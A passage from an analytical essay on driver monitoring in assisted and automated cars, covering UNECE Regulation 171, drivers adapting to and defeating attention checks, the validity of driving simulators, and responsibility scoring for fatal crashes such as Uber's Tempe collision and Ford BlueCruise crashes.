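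UNECE Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. That description would fit the second driver if she were completely absorbed in her thoughts, but the required tests check whether her hands are on the wheel and where her eyes or head are pointing. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring looks for physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

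The time limits are also partly a compromise. Mütze reports that the five seconds came from simplifying the EU's limit of 3.5 seconds plus 1.5, which turned an exception into the rule. He would prefer two seconds, because a 2006 naturalistic study found that looking away for longer than that at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study compared glances with normal driving, so the figure may not apply to a car that keeps its own lane and distance. With assistance, a three-second glance might be safer on an empty motorway but still dangerous when the car has missed an obstacle. A two-second limit would also produce more warnings for harmless glances, which drivers may learn to ignore.

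Since 2024, the rules have moved towards requiring less contact with the wheel and relying more on monitoring the driver's eyes. The first set of amendments (the 01 series) lets cars start some manoeuvres themselves and omit requests to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). Since 26 September 2025, it has bound the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). Under the original version, a driver who kept her eyes on the motorway and her hands in her lap would have received a warning within ten seconds. In a car approved for hands-off driving, she now counts as engaged, although her attention and her understanding of the car haven't changed.

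GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that UNECE's members adopted a 02 series of amendments in June 2026. The countries that apply the regulation have six months from formal notice to object, so the series can't take effect before December 2026. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it permits a car to overtake without requesting the driver's approval. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it everywhere else, including in towns.

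A further proposal, due for a vote in November 2026, would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the car would have to prompt the driver to hold the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ends, which is about 250 metres at 130 km/h. The proposal also mentions a three-second limit on how long a glance at the dashboard can be taken into account, and would not let a car start a manoeuvre if the driver has been disengaged for more than two seconds, so a glance could prevent a lane change without being long enough to trigger a warning.

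In January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions of the rules before amending them, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The task force chair replied that the amendments add new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the parent group said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Neither chair cited an evaluation. Norway also welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that the cars were becoming too similar to fully automated ones.

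### How drivers adapt

People change their behaviour as they get used to automation. Mütze cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers experienced in assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In a four-week field trial involving IIHS, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they used the system. They were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone than when driving manually.

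These results can't show exactly how much of the change automation caused. Drivers choose when to turn the system on, and they may do so on easy roads where they would have used their phones anyway. But the growth over time in Reagan and colleagues' study is harder to explain this way, unless the drivers also moved to easier roads.

Drivers also adapt to the monitoring. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They typically responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and warnings escalated much less often after the first week. But over the same period, they became more likely to look away or do something else in the moments around a warning. They had learned how to stop the warning, and with a torque sensor, a driver can do that by pushing the wheel slightly without looking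 up.

Judged by the number of escalated warnings, the drivers would have appeared to become more attentive over the month, even though they were becoming less attentive. Fourteen drivers of one car are too few to show how common this pattern is, and pushing on the wheel would have been less likely to satisfy a camera-based monitor.

The largest attempt to change such behaviour is Tesla's recall of December 2023, which covered about two million cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspensions from the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

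In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's first tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of updated cars.

Twenty crashes justify an inquiry, but they can't show by themselves that the update failed. That would require knowing how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on, and how many crashes to expect over the same distance without the update. Even if the crash rate fell, the warnings might have made drivers more attentive or irritated them enough to use Autopilot less, and only the first would be an improvement in supervision. To tell which had happened, Tesla could have sent the update to a randomly chosen half of the cars first and compared both crashes and time spent looking at the road. But withholding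 a safety remedy from the other half for long would have been hard to justify.

Europe has less evidence. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform in use. It defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision with the system on that injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off equipment such as airbags. ETSC complains that no central EU agency investigates such crashes, whereas American manufacturers must report them to NHTSA. A count of serious collisions also omits the times an inattentive driver avoided one by luck, which would be more useful for assessing supervision.

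### Aiming at the threshold

Drivers can do just enough to meet any fixed threshold. In the interviews with Tesla users, some drivers kept just enough weight on the wheel to avoid a warning. Camera monitoring makes this harder but also relies on thresholds. Under Regulation 171, a driver who has looked away must look back for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. If a manufacturer used 200 milliseconds throughout and did nothing else, a driver who looked away once for 5.1 seconds would get a warning, but one who repeatedly looked at her phone for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would not, even though she spent 96% of the trip looking at her phone.

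UNECE anticipated this and requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by making drivers look back at the road for longer or by warning them immediately. But it doesn't set a numerical limit, so how well the safeguard works depends on the manufacturer. Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in any 30 would flag the driver with the phone early in her third glance. It could also flag someone looking for a house number on an unfamiliar street, unless the software counts looking at the houses as relevant to driving.

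Manufacturers can also design to a threshold without intending to deceive. Frequent warnings annoy customers, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to delay them as long as the rules allow. Suppose that, per 1,000 kilometres, a car's drivers look away 100 times for between three and five seconds and 20 times for longer. They would get 120 warnings with a three-second limit but only 20 with a five-second limit. Anyone who measured inattention by counting warnings would wrongly conclude that the longer limit had made the drivers six times as attentive.

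Manufacturers can make similar adjustments to the map of permitted areas. In many cars, the central screen now shows speed and navigation alongside music and apps. If manufacturers could count that screen as relevant to driving, a driver could choose songs for as long as she liked without a warning. Mütze writes that ETSC therefore proposed excluding the dashboard, and UNECE adopted the proposal. Manufacturers still decide on the other areas, subject to approval, and could move their displays towards the windscreen, where the camera can hardly distinguish a glance at the display from one at the road.

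This makes results from different cars hard to compare. Two brands may draw the areas differently, use different cameras and choose different limits below the legal maximum. If one reports that its drivers are attentive 95% of the time and the other 90%, the difference may come entirely from the software. Researchers could check this by having the same drivers use both cars, recording their gaze with an independent camera and applying one definition to all the recordings.

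### Looking at the hazard and doing nothing

A camera measures only where a driver is looking, even if nobody can fool it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested on a closed track whether watching the road is enough to prevent a crash. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle, which then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, although some had received explicit instructions about the car's limits and their duty to supervise.

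Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. They saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. They lacked the practical grasp of the system's abilities that the tracing condition requires, and watching the road did not supply it. Even after receiving the instructions, a driver may correctly repeat that the car can miss stationary objects and still not apply this to the object in front of her after half an hour of faultless driving.

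The test track may have exaggerated the effect. Participants could reasonably assume that researchers would not let them have a dangerous crash, and a rubbish bag hardly requires an emergency manoeuvre. The 28% rate is therefore a poor estimate for real roads. But even a few drivers who looked attentive and failed to act would be enough to show that gaze isn't sufficient, and there were many in the experiment.

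Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at how 76 drivers responded to such obstacles in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their responses. However, drivers who had trusted the car to avoid the obstacle generally reacted later or not at all, and they were the only ones who crashed. People may describe their trust differently after a crash, so the link could be weaker than it looks. Still, the result suggests that a manufacturer would learn more about a driver's readiness by finding out what she expects the car to do than by checking whether her hands are on the wheel.

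If holding the wheel doesn't help drivers react, as this result suggests, the recent rule changes allowing hands-off driving may reduce safety less than critics fear. But the rules now depend even more on where drivers look, and looking at the road did not prevent the crashes either. ETSC likewise objects that a driver looking at the road may be thinking about something else. The test-track drivers show that someone can also be thinking about the road and still misjudge the car.

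Regulation 171 addresses drivers' understanding of the system separately. Manufacturers must explain the system's capabilities and limits free of charge, in language non-experts can follow, and must not mislead customers about how automated the car is. The system's messages should also encourage drivers to understand their responsibilities. But UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this material. No one has to check that drivers know what to look for, although the car checks every few seconds whether they are looking at the road.

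### A crude measure, all the time

A defender of driver monitoring could reply that it is there to prevent crashes and need not measure control, just as a seat-belt alarm saves lives without testing whether anyone understands collisions. On this view, a crude measure that runs all the time protects people better than a valid one that is rarely used. A thorough interview might show exactly what a driver knows, but she would take it once, perhaps when she bought the car, and it couldn't wake her up on a motorway at night two years later.

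This may well be right as a claim about protection. Suppose 100 dangerous moments would occur without any safeguards. In 60 of them the driver is looking away, and in the other 40 she is looking at the hazard but expects the car to handle it. A monitor that prevents 70% of the first kind prevents 42. A perfect course on the car's limits, whose lessons drivers never forget, prevents the 40 of the second kind. The imperfect monitor therefore prevents slightly more than the perfect course, and real courses are much less effective than that, as the instructions on the test track showed.

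The same numbers show why the monitor's reports should not serve as a score for control. Without the monitor, the driver is looking at the hazard in 40 of the 100 dangerous moments. With it, 58 dangerous moments remain, and the driver is looking at the hazard in 40 of them, or 69%. The better the monitor works as a safeguard, the larger the share of remaining dangerous moments in which it reports an attentive driver. A manufacturer that cited these reports after a crash as evidence that the driver had been in control would be relying on the monitor where it is least informative.

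A report that the driver was *not* looking is more useful. Like a slow takeover, it can be good evidence that a particular driver lacked the means to intervene at a particular moment. Monitoring provides this evidence from ordinary drivers on real roads, which a simulator cannot do.

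## From driving simulators to real roads

Only five of the 129 takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. How far simulator results hold in ordinary use, known as their ecological validity, depends on which aspects of the results need to match the road. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road. It has relative validity if it puts the conditions in the same order as on the road, or shows similar differences between them, even though the values themselves differ.

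### The same values or the same order

*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* shows how simulated and real driving can differ. Researchers tested drivers in both settings after a placebo and after two doses of THC, the main active substance in cannabis. They measured how much the car weaved within its lane and how long drivers took to respond when the car ahead changed speed.

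| | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaving on the road (cm) | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Weaving in the simulator (cm) | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Response delay on the road (seconds) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Response delay in the simulator (seconds) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

The simulator ranked the doses by weaving in the same order as the road test and gave nearly the same values. Its values for response delay were too low, and the longest delay came at 20 mg in the simulator but at 10 mg on the road. The delay data came from only about a dozen drivers, so this difference in order may be due to chance. But a simulator can clearly be valid for one measure and not for another, so validating it for steering shows little about whether it is valid for reaction times.

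*Beyond Basics* treats absolute validity as the absence of a statistical difference between simulator and road. This is a lenient test, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. A safer test would be to fix a margin in advance, such as 0.2 seconds, and require evidence that the two settings differ by less than that.

A manufacturer choosing between two warnings needs only relative validity, but a regulator setting a threshold needs either absolute validity or a reliable way to convert simulator values into road values. Suppose the regulator requires 95% of drivers to take over within four seconds, and in a simulator 90% do so with warning A and 80% with warning B. If the simulator has relative validity, A is also better on the road, but both warnings might pass there, or neither. The same problem arises with a minimum rating of felt control, such as 7 out of 10.

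The conversion also has to work for the slowest drivers, and an average doesn't show how slow they were. Zhang and colleagues note that published averages also leave out participants who didn't react at all. If two of 20 drivers never take over, the average for the other 18 may look excellent.

### What the comparisons found

In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) compared 25 people in a simulator with drivers filmed by drones on German motorways. They rebuilt the filmed situations in CARLA, the simulation software that George and colleagues also used for their faulty car. When another vehicle cut in, the participants braked realistically in 89% of cases. Their strategic manoeuvres were much less realistic. Participants started them too early on average, and in 26% of cases didn't carry them out at all. Rebling and colleagues mainly blame the restricted field of view and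 the lack of a rear view. A takeover can involve both kinds of behaviour, since a driver may have to brake at once and then decide whether the next lane is free.

Older comparisons also gave mixed results. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that compared a simulator directly with a real vehicle. About half of the simulators achieved absolute or relative validity, and a third achieved neither. Because some of the successful half had only relative validity, fewer than half may be good enough for setting a threshold. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid. The studies mostly measured aspects of ordinary driving, such as speed, lane position and errors.

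There is even less evidence on where drivers look. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) found only one study that compared gaze on the road with gaze in a high-fidelity simulator. It established absolute validity for situations of medium to high demand, but supervising a car on an empty motorway is undemanding. *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, a review of reviews, found that performance in simulators is generally associated with performance in road tests, but that there is a lack of evidence on absolute validity and on whether the same person gets the same result when tested twice.

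*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) provides the most direct comparison of takeovers in a simulator and on the road. The study tested 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 others in a Tesla on English motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. A recorded voice asked the drivers to switch the automation on or to resume control, and these requests were not urgent.

| Median time in seconds | Simulator | Motorway |
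| --- | --- | --- |
| Handing control to the automation | 4.20 | 3.18 |
| Taking control back | 4.56 | 3.08 |

Eriksson and colleagues accept that the simulator lacked absolute validity, but argue for strong relative validity because the times for taking control back had a correlation of 0.97 between the two settings. However, they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before calculating the correlation. If five matched pairs of drivers took 3, 4, 5, 6 and 15 seconds in the simulator and 10, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 seconds on the road, the correlation would be −0.57, but after sorting it would be almost exactly 1.

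The 0.97 therefore shows that the two distributions had a similar shape, including a tail of slow drivers, but not that conditions keep their order from simulator to road. The experiment had only two conditions, handing over and taking back. Taking back was slower than handing over in the simulator but slightly faster on the motorway. The motorway difference is only a tenth of a second, so the reversal is weak evidence against relative validity, but nothing in these results supports it.

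The 1.5-second gap in taking control back may not be due to the road alone. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a central touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers also had training and experience with driver assistance that the simulator drivers lacked. Eriksson and colleagues think the setting explains most of the gap, since earlier studies of other in-car tasks found similar gaps. They may be right, but confirming it would require testing equally experienced drivers with the same controls in both settings.

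### Danger, boredom and students

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may see less reason to hurry in a simulator because a crash there hurts nobody. This fits the slower takeovers in Eriksson and colleagues' simulator. But the drivers in the THC study responded faster in the simulator than on the road, so one can't simply subtract a second from every simulator result.

Participants in real-traffic studies aren't always responsible for the car's safety. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors into real traffic jams to study Level 3 automation. The assessors sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road while a hidden professional drove. The assessors kept watching the traffic, which Level 3 doesn't require drivers to do. However, the researchers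 had asked them to monitor the system and think aloud, and driving assessors are probably more vigilant than most people.

Short sessions make drivers look more attentive than they would be after months of use. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant completed nine sessions, and the car requested a takeover 30 to 60 seconds after each one began. That is too little time for participants to become disengaged the way drivers did over four weeks in the field trial that Mütze cites. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) lists its short driving periods as a limitation, along with its straight, empty road and its sample of mostly young college students.

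Using students as participants may matter less for reaction times, because age had no consistent effect in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. It could be a bigger problem when researchers measure understanding. George and colleagues recruited from a technical university, where people may know more about the weaknesses of automation than the average car buyer.

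### Expecting the failure

Drivers also face far more failures in experiments than in ordinary driving. Zhang and colleagues found that people took control about 1 second faster the second time than the first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested under several conditions, so many published averages probably include responses from people who had already practised.

Road experiments have the same problem. Eriksson and colleagues issued a request every 30 to 45 seconds in both settings, so their motorway drivers were well practised too. Comparing the two settings can't show how much faster the practice made them, because requests were equally frequent in the simulator. The assessors in the traffic jams received a request about every seven minutes.

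A hypothetical example shows how much the frequency of failures alone could matter when they are silent, meaning they come without warning. Suppose a driver supervises a car that overtakes motorcycles by itself. Occasionally the car fails to detect one and steers towards it, which at first looks like an ordinary close pass. Every 0.2 seconds of drifting doubles the odds, in her mind, that the car has made a mistake. She decides to act when a mistake seems as likely as not, and then needs another 0.5 seconds to turn the wheel.

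In the experiment, each two-minute trial has nine overtakes and one failure, so the odds of a failure start at 1 to 8. Making them even takes three doublings, or 0.6 seconds, and her intervention latency is 1.1 seconds. In ordinary use, she has one failure in six months and about 1,800 overtakes without one, so the odds start at 1 to 1,800 and making them even takes nearly 11 doublings, or 2.2 seconds. Her latency rises to 2.7 seconds, although her eyesight, reflexes and attention have not changed.

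At 50 km/h, the car travels 22 metres in the extra 1.6 seconds. If the car would hit the motorcycle two seconds after starting to drift, the driver prevents every crash in the experiment but not the one in ordinary use. A more cautious driver who acts at odds of 1 to 4 would react 0.4 seconds sooner in both settings, so the gap would stay the same. Making the car ten times as reliable would add another 0.7 seconds to the latency in ordinary use.

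A simulator experiment may correctly identify the better of two designs but misjudge how much better it is. Suppose a steering wheel that moves noticeably halves the time a driver takes to recognise mistakes. If that time falls from 0.6 to 0.3 seconds in the experiment but from 2.2 to 1.1 seconds in ordinary use, the experiment greatly understates the benefit.

Real drivers don't calculate odds, and the doubling time is invented. Six months of faultless driving would probably also make the driver watch the road less, which would widen the gap.

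Instructions can lead people to expect a failure before one happens, as George and colleagues' warning about their automation probably did. Zhang and colleagues found that people took control about 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate the request, although this estimate comes from at most five studies. But a general warning may not be enough to prevent crashes, since even explicit instructions didn't prevent all of them in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Repeated failures therefore probably affect expectations more than a warning does.

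Instructions can also slow people down. Eriksson and colleagues told drivers to comply with a request only when they felt it was safe, to reduce the pressure to respond at once. A response time is hard to interpret without knowing the participants' instructions.

### What ordinary driving can't show

Naturalistic studies record people's everyday trips, so they avoid staged failures and short sessions. Their main weakness is that critical events are rare. If each driver has one silent failure in six months, 100 drivers will together have about 17 in a month. Even if the drivers reacted in time to all 17, the true share of late reactions could plausibly be as high as 16%, because at that rate, 17 timely reactions in a row would happen about one time in 20. A regulator who requires 95% of drivers to react in time couldn't approve the car on this evidence.

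Those 17 failures would also happen on different roads, at different speeds and to different people, so if drivers with a new warning react faster, the reason may be that they met easier situations.

Recordings don't reveal what drivers understood either. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point to naturalistic studies of how often and why drivers take over on their own initiative. A camera may show that a driver braked as another car was merging, but not whether she knew that the automation handles merging badly, distrusted it in general or wanted to be polite. The assessors in the traffic jams took over without a request 43 times, and their comments helped explain why. They often wanted to prevent a conflict or keep the traffic moving. The number of takeovers also seemed to depend on the experimenter or the traffic. Three of the four experimenters more often let a situation develop, such as a growing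 gap to the car ahead, which led to many takeovers without a request.

### Combining simulator and road

*Beyond Basics* describes a proper test of relative validity, using alcohol as an example. Researchers compare sober and drunk driving in a simulator and on the road, and check whether alcohol has a similar effect in each. For takeovers, they could try two warnings in both settings, with the same drivers and controls. They would test relative validity by checking whether the difference between the warnings is similar in both. The gap between the settings would also help them estimate how to convert simulator results to road results.

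Such conversions exist for other measures. Research on road design for the U.S. Department of Transportation showed that models can estimate how to adjust speeds for the simulator's configuration. *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* suggests that a conversion factor could make its results apply to real cars, but that the factor probably depends on the simulator. It may also depend on the task. Eriksson and colleagues' simulator times were 1.32 times the road times for handing over control and 1.48 times for taking it back. Applying the 1.32 factor to taking back control would predict a road time of 3.45 seconds, compared with the observed 3.08.

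If failures are frequent in both settings, converting results from one to the other will not remove the effect of that frequency. To measure it, researchers could invite people who have used a system for months to a test track and randomly divide them into two groups. One group would first experience several failures and the other none. Everyone would then face the same unannounced failure and afterwards explain what they had expected the car to do. This would show how much practice shortens latency, and whether slow drivers had misunderstood the car or just missed the obstacle.

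The drawback is that each person can be surprised only once, so the method needs more participants. The 106 drivers in the *Automation Expectation Mismatch* experiments each faced one conflict, whereas George and colleagues got 192 failures from 24 people. Owners who come to a test track also know they are in an experiment, so even the unpractised group would probably be more alert than on an ordinary drive.

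## Scoring control after fatal crashes

A fatal crash involves a real failure that nobody has warned the driver to expect, and even a test track can't fully reproduce those conditions. Investigators can also obtain software logs, training records and interviews with managers, most of which researchers never see. Crashes are therefore a tempting source of evidence for scoring control, although the scoring can start only after someone has died.

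### From a timeline to a verdict

The analyst first reconstructs what the vehicle and the people did, working back from the last seconds to decisions made months or years earlier. She then lists everyone who could have changed the outcome and asks what each person knew about the system, what they could have done, and what they understood as their own responsibility.

The list has to include people whose last chance to prevent the crash came long before it, such as an engineer who had a year to change the software. An analyst who looks only at the last seconds will blame the driver almost automatically, because by then only the driver can act, and may have just two seconds to brake.

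Calvert and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to three crashes: the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a Tesla's collision with a parked police car in California two months later. They first examined operational control, meaning who was steering and braking. They found no gap in control at this level, because the automation was doing both in all three cases and could hand control back to the driver at any time. They found a gap only when they examined meaningful human control. Tracking failed because none of the cars braked suitably for the object in its path, although moral, social and legal reasons all favoured braking. Tracing also failed for both the drivers and the designers.

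Calvert and colleagues judge tracking from one event per car. A collision alone doesn't show how responsive a car is, because a car that brakes for 99 pedestrians could still hit the hundredth. They accept that an accident doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control, and that humans might have crashed too. They doubt the drivers' abilities mostly because of general research on how badly people monitor automation, and have little evidence about these three drivers.

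They also had to work with early information, using police statements in the press for the police car and the preliminary report for Tempe. They recorded that the Tempe operator braked less than a second before the collision, but investigators later established that she braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### Tempe, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the full account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's self-driving division had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental system, which did all the driving on a fixed route. The operator, an employee in the driver's seat, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

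| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it | |
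| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | |
| 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gently | |
| 0.02 | | Steers left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

Two design decisions largely explain the system's behaviour. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that this one was steadily crossing the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

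The second decision was to make the system wait one second in emergencies, when only harder or more abrupt braking than Uber allowed could prevent a collision. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system didn't alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after the second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

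These rules are better evidence about tracking than the collision, because they would have applied to anyone crossing away from a crosswalk whom the software kept reclassifying. A rater can therefore conclude that the car did not respond to an important reason in all such situations. The delay did follow one human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking. If the rater listed only the company's reasons, the car would have tracked them as designed.

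Simulations also show what a different mechanism, Volvo's own emergency braking, would have done. Uber's system switched this braking off whenever it drove the car, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated its braking with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre that recreated the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

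### What the operator, the company and the authorities did

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. Someone who waited to see whether the car would brake, as drivers did in the test-track experiments, would have lost some of that time.

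Uber had given its operators at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. She had never received a reprimand and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations did that job without experience in safety management. A camera filmed the operator on every trip, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed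 nine of them, so its managers had evidence that some operators weren't watching the road.

Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission if they tested with an operator in the car. NHTSA had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it did not require these assessments or evaluate them. By the time of the final report, 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

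The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also named Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency doesn't assign blame, and the law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The reports were not written as a basis for responsibility scores.

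Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. This outcome doesn't settle who met the tracing condition. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop of 11 experts from research, industry and government, who distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility. They warned that the underlying problem may persist if the law addresses only the person who is nominally liable.

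### Scoring the Tempe crash

The following scores use the evaluation cascade's four aspects and a scale from 0 to 5. They are the author's own judgements, not those of the NTSB or the Delft researchers.

| | Operator | Uber's self-driving division | Arizona and NHTSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Involvement | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Understanding | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Moral awareness | 4 | 2 | 2 |

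Uber gets a 5 for operation because its software was driving. It gets a 4 for understanding. Its engineers knew the braking limits and its trainers prepared operators for people stepping into the road, but the company underestimated how quickly people supervising a reliable system stop paying attention. It gets a 2 for moral awareness because it relied heavily on the operator as a safeguard and did little to check on her.

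The operator gets a 4 for moral awareness because she knew preventing collisions was her job and that Uber prohibited phones. After the crash, she told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which the recorded data contradict. Her account may suggest she knew what others would hold against her, but it is weak evidence of what she thought before the crash. The authorities get a 2 because Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but still allowed other companies to test in the same way in late 2019.

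The cascade's rule carries forward the lowest of the four highest scores, which is 4. The person-first rule requires understanding and moral awareness in the same agent and gives a score of 3, which comes from the operator.

The operator's understanding is the most debatable score. The NTSB found that she was knowledgeable about the system and that knowledge was not a factor in the crash. A rater could therefore give her a 4, which would raise the person-first result to 4. Another might count the practical ability to supervise as part of understanding and give her a 1, which would lower the result to 2. The cascade's result would be 4 in either case, because Uber supplies the understanding. But if a rater gave the operator a 2 for moral awareness, on the grounds that nobody who truly accepted the job would have watched television, both rules would give a 2.

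Calvert and colleagues found that nobody met the tracing condition, but there is a respectable argument for a high tracing score. The operator had the training and knew her duty when she set off, and the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road. Her responsibility would then trace back to her choice to stream it, as a drunk driver's traces back to his choice to drink. On this view, tracking failed in the Tempe crash but tracing was largely intact.

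The best reply is that her ability to do the job was already in doubt. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that comes with reliable automation. The show started before that trip, so boredom during the trip can't explain it, but the 73 uneventful laps she had already done might. Still, most people who are bored at work don't break a safety rule for an entire trip, so a middle score seems more defensible than either extreme.

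Uber's scores of 4 and 2 may not describe any single person, since the engineers who designed the braking delay and the managers who removed the second operator were probably different people. The investigators documented policies, staffing and software in detail but published little about what individual engineers considered their own responsibility, so a rater has to infer that from what the company did.

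### Fatal crashes under partial automation

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the barrier at the start of an exit, killing its driver. Federal investigators concluded in 2020 that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too much on the car, and that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was ineffective. He had earlier complained that Autopilot steered towards that same barrier, so he would have done well on a test of whether he knew the car's faults, perhaps better than most Tesla owners, but he did not act on that knowledge on the day of the crash.

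Two more recent crashes involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night in early 2024, one at 120 km/h in San Antonio and the other at 117 km/h in Philadelphia. Three people in the other vehicles died. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

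In San Antonio, the driver was distracted by the car's central screen and kept glancing back at the road. Each glance reset the timer for Ford's distraction warning, so the car treated the driver as attentive enough. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using her phone. Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the driver's view of the road, so she could have used a phone held there without triggering a warning.

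The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, as in the standard example of tracing. Responsibility for the crash is easy to trace to her decision to drive, and prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date. But the driver's clear blame doesn't mean the car was well controlled, since she was driving about 43 km/h over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB found that Ford contributed to the crash by not properly integrating its speed control with BlueCruise, which permitted the excessive speed. Shepardson reports that Ford responded by pointing out that one driver had been drunk and promising to consider the agency's recommendations seriously. A tracing score that counts only the best-placed person would miss Ford's part in this crash, which is a reason to report the scores for every agent.

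### Selection, hindsight and blame

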